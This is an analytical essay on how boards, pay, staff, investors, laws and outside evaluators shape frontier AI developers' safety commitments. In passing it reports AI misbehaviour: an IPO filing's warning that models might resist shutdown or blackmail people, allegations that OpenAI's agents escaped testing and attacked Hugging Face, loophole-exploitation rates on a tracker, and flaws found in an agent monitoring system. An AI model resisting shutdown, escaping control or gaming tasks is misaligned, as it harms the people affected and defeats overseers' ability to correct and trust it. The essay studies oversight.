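Directors have another reason to want reports: shareholders may sue them for not having any. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts recognise a duty of oversight that dates from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. *Politicians and nonprofits will struggle to keep AI in check* (Saviano, 2024) calls this a foundational but minimal standard. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems, especially legal ones, to their attention. Under later decisions, they breach the duty if they make no such effort or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings.

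*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) involved a board with no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings. The company argued that it had followed the food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. One can easily make the same argument about a company whose only product is an AI model.

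In January 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Executives have to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. The ruling is directly relevant to the emails at OpenAI, because if executives responsible for testing received a credible warning and kept it from the board, a plaintiff could argue that they had breached their own duty. The plaintiff would have to show bad faith, though, and a sincere but mistaken belief that the tests were secure enough would not qualify. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had heard about the harassment and responded.

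A voluntary policy can therefore acquire some legal weight even if nobody sues over the policy itself. Suppose a framework requires staff to report to the board when a model crosses a threshold, and the directors receive a report, record it in the minutes and do nothing. After a disaster, shareholders who obtain those minutes can show that the directors knew. Without the framework, there might have been no report and no record. Directors are still better protected by having the system and responding to its reports than by going without a framework, as a cautious lawyer might advise, because without one they would look more like Blue Bell's directors. An independent committee under the Accord would create more such records and require directors to respond more often.

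These claims seldom succeed, so they may not worry directors much in practice. The *Caremark* court thought this was possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Plaintiffs must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. They must present detailed facts early, often with only the board's own papers to draw on. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must usually first persuade the court that the directors could not fairly decide whether to bring it. Even *Marchand*, a success by the standards of such cases, ended in a settlement rather than a judgment against the directors.

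The subject matter is a further obstacle, because Delaware courts apply the duty more readily to breaches of law than to business risks. After Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders sued, alleging that the board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on it for more than two years. The court was critical of the directors' performance but dismissed the case in 2022 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors had violated the law or acted in bad faith. Breaking a voluntary framework is not in itself illegal. But California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which could turn some broken promises into legal violations.

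Marcus argues that OpenAI's board should be liable if it does nothing about the ignored warnings. Shareholders who sued would face all the obstacles above. The Delaware attorney general may be a more plausible plaintiff because she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity". SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's duty would not automatically apply to its directors.

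### What counts of board oversight measure

Surveys of company filings suggest that boards in general pay much more attention to AI than they used to. The accounting firm EY found that 48% of the Fortune 100 companies it examined in 2025 mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 40% had assigned AI to at least one board committee, up from 11%. Technology committees are rarer. Saviano of EY put the share of S&P 500 companies with one at 13% in 2024.

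A company can be included in these counts by adding a few words to the description of its audit committee. If that committee meets eight times a year for three hours and divides its time equally among ten subjects, including AI, directors spend 2.4 hours a year on AI. Another board might spend two full days with its engineers and use the same wording in its annual filing. Some of the rise from 16% to 48% may also have occurred because investors began asking about AI and lawyers copied other companies' wording.

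Most of these companies only use AI. A bank's directors may need to know whether a model rejects loan applicants unfairly, and a retailer's directors whether a chatbot has invented a refund policy. These are proper subjects for a board, but overseeing them doesn't teach directors how to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are only five of the Fortune 100, so the percentages could double without any change in how their boards handle a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025 and are not in the count.

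## Pay, reputation, staff pressure and legal exposure

Directors set the chief executive's pay, so they can reward caution without blocking a launch. No leading AI developer appears to have disclosed a rule tying executives' pay to keeping its frontier safety commitments. Published pay plans mostly reward executives for staying and for raising the company's value.

### What executives gain from launching early

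Anthropic disclosed its executives' pay when it went public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports two kinds of condition on the shares and options they received in 2026, neither of which concerns safety. The executives had to keep working at the company, and the registration of the share sale had to take effect.

Dario and Daniela Amodei also receive salaries of $1.38 million each, but their shares matter far more. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a first-day closing price of $97.17, at which 240 million shares were worth about $23.3 billion. A 1% move in the price changes the value of those shares by $233 million, or about 170 years' salary. An ordinary safety bonus would hardly matter to someone with that much stock.

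A safety condition on new share awards might influence executives. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, values the awards that each of the Amodeis received in 2026 at about $505 million if the company is worth $2 trillion. Boards can also set unusual conditions. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk two awards that depend on its market value, and one of them also requires a human colony on Mars. A board could similarly make an award depend on a clean report from an external auditor.

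Gerut also reports that each Anthropic founder has pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Founders who give away that much have less to gain personally from a higher share price, but they may care about the price just as much if they want to fund large charitable projects.

Shares can also reward caution, because an accident could destroy much of their value. But shareholders bear only part of the harm. Suppose that launching a month early would raise a company's value by 2% but add a 1% chance of an accident that halves it. The expected loss from the accident is 0.5%, so shareholders still gain on average. If the accident would also harm outsiders by five times the company's value, their expected loss is 5% of that value, and the early launch does more harm than good overall.

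A new model can bring in a lot of revenue. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its growth sped up after it launched Astra. Annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and the company expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. The increase is worth about $1.7 billion a month, so if Astra accounted for even a tenth of it, each month without the model would cost OpenAI about $170 million. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on models that compared poorly with its rivals' at the time. An executive who delays a model would expect to see the cost in the next quarterly results.

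### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft has come closest to paying executives for safety, though its scheme covers cybersecurity and does not mention frontier AI commitments. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had by then started a programme of improvements, called the Secure Future Initiative in its 2024 *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*. In May 2024, the company announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security.

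Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress the terms a month later. From July 2024, one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus would depend only on the board pay committee's assessment of that executive's cybersecurity work. If individual performance accounted for 30% of a $5 million bonus, that assessment would determine $500,000, or 10% of the total.

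The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to cut his bonus for the year that had just ended because he accepted some responsibility for the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, a cut equal to about 7% of his total pay. That total, mostly in shares, still rose by 63% to $79.1 million.

The scheme probably got executives' attention, since each had to show the pay committee some security work every year. But it followed a serious breach, a critical government report and a congressional hearing, any of which could have had the same effect. The committee relies on its own judgement, so outsiders can't tell what an executive would have to do to lose the money. An AI developer could adapt the scheme fairly easily to cover protecting model weights, which is already a security task, but a bonus for following its whole safety framework would be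 harder to design.

### What research on such bonuses has found

Many companies already link pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined how companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms, did this, and raised two objections to the practice.

First, the goals cover only a few of the things that matter to a few of the people a company affects. An executive paid to improve those may neglect the rest, which could leave people worse off overall. AI developers could easily make this mistake. If a bonus depended on the number of jailbreaks fixed, managers might take staff off slower work on models that deceive their testers. Karnofsky suspected that the ASL-3 security standard had a similar effect at Anthropic, even without a bonus.

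Bebchuk and Tallarita's second objection is that executives influence their own pay. A vague goal can become a way to pay them more regardless of results, and investors need enough information to notice. In almost all cases, Bebchuk and Tallarita found, outsiders could not tell whether the ESG goals gave executives a real incentive. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, compared results across a larger sample, the S&P 500. Executives missed all their ESG targets at about 2% of the companies that disclosed the outcome, and missed all their financial targets at about 22%. Easy targets seem a more likely explanation for the gap than unusually good ESG work.

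Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), by contrast, found that S&P 500 companies that added social and environmental criteria to executive pay went on to reduce emissions and plan for the longer term. In an international sample, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) found that such pay was associated with better ESG results but not better financial ones. Companies that adopt these criteria may already intend to improve, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the pay itself.

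Both sets of findings could be right, since companies can measure their emissions but have no similar measure of how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe. AI executives' pay should probably depend on work that others can check, such as finishing an outside test before launch. Signatories of Britain's Women in Finance Charter similarly link senior pay to their published diversity targets.

### Staff who leave, object or stay

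AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. A company that breaks its safety promises may struggle to hire or keep them. This pressure comes from people executives know and need, and it doesn't depend on a regulator noticing the broken promise.

Anthropic uses its mission to recruit, but it also pays well. According to Fortune (2026), it offers base salaries above $400,000 and has worried about what happens when its staff become extremely rich. A researcher whose shares are about to become available has a reason to stay despite a decision they dislike. Wealth could also make it easier to object, because someone who has sold enough shares to retire can afford to resign.

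In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolved the team. His resignation drew public attention to a neglected promise, and OpenAI lost a senior researcher, but it didn't restore the team.

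The dispute later went to court. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants OpenAI to pause in the state until it reinstates the 20% commitment and follows its own published framework. Few people have legal standing to sue over a company's research budget, so the resignation was probably the more serious sanction.

Staff had more success in opposing OpenAI's exit agreements. Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known of the provision. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from these agreements. The practice was easy to describe, it embarrassed Altman personally, and OpenAI gave up little by ending it. People who ask a company to stop a profitable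 launch have none of these advantages.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked companies not to punish criticism and to create anonymous ways to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. Anthropic's current reporting policy meets some of these requests.

In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" made staff pressure over the speed of development public. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone and that the other steps have to apply to the whole industry. The executives had therefore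 adopted the language of pacing and one of the less demanding measures. It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced them, because the Hugging Face attack happened the same month and would have worried them anyway.

Staff do not always push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their threat to leave to bring Altman back. A company needs some safety researchers, but it may decide it can do without particular ones, as OpenAI's three dismissals in October 2026 showed.

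### Investors and customers

Shareholders of a listed company can vote on proposals that ask for a report or a change in how the board oversees AI. Nearly all these votes are advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority. None of the four below passed:

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | About 43% |
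| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI oversight in the charter of a board committee | About 7% |

The proposals at Netflix and Apple received the most support, although neither company was a leading developer of frontier models. Both were requests for information only, which investors tend to find easier to support than a change to the board. Alphabet's 7% understates support among outside shareholders. If the founders held 51% of the votes and opposed the proposal, that 7% would be about 14% of the remaining votes.

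A board might still respond to a vote of 40%, because directors don't like to keep losing support from large investors. But none of these proposals asked a company to keep a frontier safety commitment. For its 2025 meeting, Microsoft listed a proposal for a report on censorship in generative AI, which could push executives towards fewer restrictions. Its next meeting is on 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026).

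Investors who are about to buy shares have more influence, because the company wants their money. US law also requires the company to tell them about serious risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also acknowledged that it might develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them. The filing even lists possible human extinction, which few other companies do, although long lists of risks are normal in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS.

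The warnings did not prevent a record share sale. Investors paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They had lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in October and November, but The Paypers links this to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. Perhaps investors had already taken the danger into account. They may also have thought that a catastrophe would ruin their other investments too, so avoiding Anthropic shares would do little to protect them.

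Anthropic had to put its risks in writing in the filing, and its directors had a legal reason to read it carefully. But Anthropic also had to reassure buyers, and Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, an executive who later accepts a costly delay will have to explain it to shareholders whom the company had not prepared for it.

Customers can reward some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data or invent figures, and a section of Fortune's profile of Dario Amodei is titled "Safety leads to sales". Such demand gives sales managers a reason to support safety staff, but customers mostly pay for safety they can notice. A bank gains little from knowing that a model won't help a stranger make a virus. Customers may even resist a safeguard. For example, a developer may need to keep some customer data to detect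 misuse, and Mowshowitz mentions complaints about data retention among Anthropic's commercial problems.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company that voluntarily publishes a privacy policy and then ignores it can face a claim for deceiving customers. The same reasoning applies to safety promises. Under its founding statute, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

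Suppose an AI developer says on its website that outside experts test every major model before release, and then releases one without such a test. Even if no law requires the test, the statement is false. The FTC would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which would be easier if the company had used it to sell subscriptions. A first offence of this kind usually leads to an order governing the company's conduct for up to 20 years. Breaking the order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

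Such an order can follow an executive to another job. Drizly, an online alcohol seller, claimed to protect its customers' data and then lost the records of about 2.5 million people. The FTC's order, final in January 2023, also named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he runs another company that holds data on more than 25,000 people, he has to make sure it has a security programme. The FTC rarely imposes such terms on executives, but one who expects a long career might worry more about them than about a fine the company pays.

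Investors can sue separately under securities law. They usually have to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over statements it made after a fatal crash about the safety of the 737 MAX. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million himself. Neither admitted or denied the findings.

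The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Buyers who sue over a false statement in the registration document don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, and they can sue the directors personally. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. Anthropic's directors therefore had to check its claims about safety. OpenAI's directors will face the same rules if the company lists in 2027, as The Paypers reports it might.

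### Laws that make companies keep their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than laws against deception. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside assessment and the internal governance to carry these out, but the company decides most of what it promises on these subjects.

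The law also prohibits retaliation against staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to report internally and must update officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter. An executive who keeps a report from the board could therefore be breaking the law, whereas a voluntary reporting policy may depend on an executive's goodwill.

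New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice also connect a company's safety documents to possible fines:

| Rule | What it does with a company's promises | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers follow the framework they publish | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Imposes similar duties and requires prompt reports of safety incidents | The state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
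| EU Code of Practice | Gives companies that sign it a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, under the Act | 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not an offence in itself. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. Signatories of the safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks at every level, including the body that supervises management. The Seoul pledge left open how companies should assign this responsibility, but for those that signed the chapter, the matter may now have legal consequences.

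The European fine is much larger than the Californian one. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate, the company would earn enough to cover California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes. Its annual revenue would be $67 billion, and a European fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. A finance director could treat the Californian fine as an ordinary expense, but not the European one. California's law, SB 53, may still matter to executives, because a formal finding that the company broke its own safety rules would help anyone else who wanted to sue.

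The Midas Project, a watchdog, has already complained about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, citing the company's duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework. OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune. The dispute does not appear to have led to a fine.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the AI law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had not triggered any disclosure rule, and that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. If companies make pledges to forestall regulation, as the earlier account holds, a company that had won a weaker law would not be expected to ask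 for a tougher one. But OpenAI made the request when it badly needed to convince regulators that it took safety seriously.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims, one under the state's law against unfair competition and one for public nuisance, which means endangering a considerable number of people. The first claim is that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

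According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

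The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, but a million misleading statements to customers would bring it to $2.5 billion for each defendant. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

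The complaint against OpenAI shows how staff pressure can add to legal exposure. It quotes a public warning by current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The Los Angeles Times reports that the attorney general's office is inviting anyone with relevant information to contact it.

California has named the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, but not Altman. Florida sued him personally in June 2026 over harm it says ChatGPT caused to users. The Florida suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, with possible penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". The case is mainly about a consumer product, but it has made the chief executive a defendant in a dispute over safety.

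Legal pressure has already changed what OpenAI's board can do. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's directors, warning that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment (quoted in MLex, 2025). The next month, OpenAI accepted the agreement that protects its safety committee's power to halt a release. The states got this without winning a lawsuit because OpenAI needed them not to block its restructuring.

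### Why liability can make promises vaguer

Lawyers can read the same cases as a reason to promise less. In 2024 a federal judge narrowed the SEC's fraud case against SolarWinds, the software company whose shareholders had also sued its directors. He allowed claims about a security statement on its website that detailed its password rules and access controls. He dismissed claims about more general boasts in blog posts and podcasts, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The detailed statement had kept SolarWinds in court longer than general boasts alone would have.

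If an AI developer's safety framework promises that outsiders will test every model for 30 days before release, a tester who wants more time can point to that promise. A promise of "appropriate" testing would help the tester much less, but the developer's lawyers could prefer it because it is safer for the directors.

SB 53 limits this by listing the subjects a framework must cover and requiring companies to justify material changes, but it does not require strict thresholds. A large developer can comply with modest promises, and promising more gives it more ways to break the law.

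Anthropic replaced several strict conditions with goals in February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 came into force. The timing fits the theory, but Karnofsky had begun pressing for the change seven months before the governor signed the law, and he gave other reasons. OpenAI's use of the word "ambiguous" is more direct evidence that unclear wording can help a company accused of a breach.

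Companies can also keep separate documents for legal duties and voluntary promises. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for legal duties and its Preparedness Framework for voluntary promises. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. This separation lets a company set ambitious voluntary goals without accepting a fine for each one it misses. However, directors may spend more time on the legal document, even when the company has promised more in the voluntary one.

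## Public reports, outside scores and external auditors

Directors who depend on executives for information about a model may also get it from outside sources. A company may publish an account of its tests, which journalists and rivals then criticize. Researchers may score the company against its competitors, and a director may learn from a newspaper that the company ranked last. An external auditor may report directly to a board committee. Management controls most of what goes into a public report and less of what goes into a score. Management should have the least control over an audit, if the auditor can examine whatever it chooses.

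### Safety reports that come after the launch

A public report can affect executives before it is published. If a company has to publish its test results on launch day, staff must finish the tests, write them up and get someone senior to approve the text while the launch can still be delayed. If the company can publish the report later, an executive can approve the launch before anyone has drafted it.

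Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had called the release "experimental" and thought the report could wait. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Both the White House and Seoul pledges call for public reporting, but neither sets a deadline. Outsiders also can't tell whether the executives who approved the release had seen the test results, since Google may have tested the model in time and only published late.

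Other developers had similar disputes that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI published the model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. If companies feared the consequences of breaking a promise, they should have kept these promises, because anyone could easily check whether a report was published on time. Perhaps a few critical articles were not enough to deter them. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it.

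The G7 countries have tried a more regular kind of report. Their Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental research organisation, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and published the first reports that April. All participants answer the same questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

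Filling in such a questionnaire could involve senior managers, because the answers come from departments that report to different executives, and somebody has to reconcile them and approve the result. But a policy officer could also assemble the answers from existing documents, and the published text would look much the same. If a participant says that its leaders were involved, a useful follow-up question is what they then decided.

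### Scoring companies on the White House pledge

Researchers can compare companies that publish in different formats. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the 2023 pledge. They split its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the pledge, and gave a company one point or none on each indicator. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

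The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that the average for this commitment was 17% and that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. That average counts Palantir as a zero, but a table in a longer version of the paper gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

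One indicator covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is the closest the pledge comes to addressing how power is distributed inside a company. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and publish evidence that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Two researchers looked for this evidence and scored each company separately, and the whole group discussed any disagreement. Only Google and Inflection got the point. Both had described safety assessments as part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe had written about its AI ethics engineers but had not shown that they had any power.

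Anthropic also got a zero, although it had stated a company-wide goal of speeding up safety work. The missing point lowered its overall score from 83% to 80%. By then Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and was preparing its ASL-3 safeguards. Google, which got the point, scored only 12% for risk governance in SaferAI's study. The researchers looked for different things, so these results don't contradict one another, but a director who saw only one could be misled.

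Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on disclosure. A zero means that they found no sufficient public evidence, so the company may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment to public reporting required companies to publish what they had done. It can also be sensible to keep the defences around model weights secret, because a detailed description could help a thief. Still, each of the three points for securing weights went to at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

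The method can also reward companies for saying more without doing more. A company might already restrict access to its weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely, but have published nothing about it. Adding a few paragraphs to its website could earn it three points and raise its overall score by 10 percentage points. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full points for marking AI-generated content, which accounted for four of Anthropic's 24 points. Every company also got the point for reporting what its models could do, though such reports also serve as advertising.

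The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' ordinary business. They doubt that the gap arose because the first group had longer to publish its documents, since both groups had had more than 15 months.

Inflection's result supports them. It signed in July but scored only 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six early signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, and they averaged 74%. They are large or well-funded companies with safety researchers, and they had reasons to publish long technical reports even without a promise to the White House.

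Wang and colleagues scored each company once, after it had signed, and did not score any company that hadn't signed, so the scores can't show what the pledge changed. It added four percentage points if the first group would have scored 65% without it, but 29 if they would have scored 40%. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments report, among other things, whether they did anything differently as a result.

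The scores also don't measure executives' attention. A company gets its point for internal red-teaming by publishing an adequate description of it, whether or not the chief executive read the findings or followed up on them.

### Grades meant to embarrass

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than one pledge and relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

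Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The grades for governance and accountability are more relevant to boards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December, allows a comparison:

| Company | Governance, December 2025 | Governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- |
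| Meta | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect a change in its conduct, new evidence or stricter reviewers, and readers can't tell which because the experts' individual grades are secret. The evidence behind the grades also predates the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers.

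The institute says it wants the comparison to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Directors must hear about the grades to feel that pressure, and most will hear about them through the press. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from the experts' criticism that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. A director of any of the four might have asked management about that criticism, even if the grades themselves were unsurprising.

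One way to look for an effect is to compare the experts' recommendations with what OpenAI did later. They advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before, rather than after, broad internal use. In November OpenAI described a safety review at roughly that point. But the attack on Hugging Face, in the month the Index came out, was a much stronger reason to look at models earlier. The experts also advised OpenAI to stop its leadership from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. That would reduce executives' power, and the November document, if anything, made the group's role vaguer.

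Meta's improvement is just as hard to interpret. Its overall grade rose from D to D+, and the experts credited it for a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute also observed that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have been responding more to those deadlines than to its earlier grade.

Older indexes suggest that a score may work mainly by helping people outside the company. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an index that ranked technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study drew on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. If AI scores work the same way, they may influence executives only later, through a campaign, a hearing or a shareholder proposal,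 and the resulting decisions would be hard to trace back to the score.

Other scores measure the models themselves. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of them measures how often a model exploits a loophole instead of doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, in 0.8% of cases, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did it in 50.9%. These results are harder to improve by rewriting a policy document, and a director can understand them without much help. But they don't show whether a company kept its promises, since it could score well without keeping any of them or score badly despite following its framework exactly.

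Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He can presumably question a test result better than nearly any other director in the industry. He also has ties to both the company that published the ranking and the company whose model came first. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. That answers part of the concern, but directors of a lower-ranked developer could fairly ask how Kolter keeps the two roles separate.

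### What an outside reviewer can check

Reviewers with access to a company can see more than scorers who rely on public documents, although the access varies a lot. Anthropic's annual procedural review, for example, might confirm that the right people received a Risk Report on time without judging the report's conclusions.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report recalculated how much AI had sped up the company's research. Directors who saw METR's figure would have known how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations, most done in partnership with the developer. METR did one of them, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. An evaluator working without a partnership doesn't need permission to publish, but it can't study unreleased models.

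METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, piloted a closer review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

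If OpenAI's statement is accurate, outside criticism changed one of its practices, which is better evidence of influence than a rise in a company's grade. But this was a fairly easy case, because the evaluators described specific faults to people who could fix them, and fixing them didn't require OpenAI to delay a product or give up any authority. An evaluator who concluded that a model was too dangerous to launch would be asking for much more.

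### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

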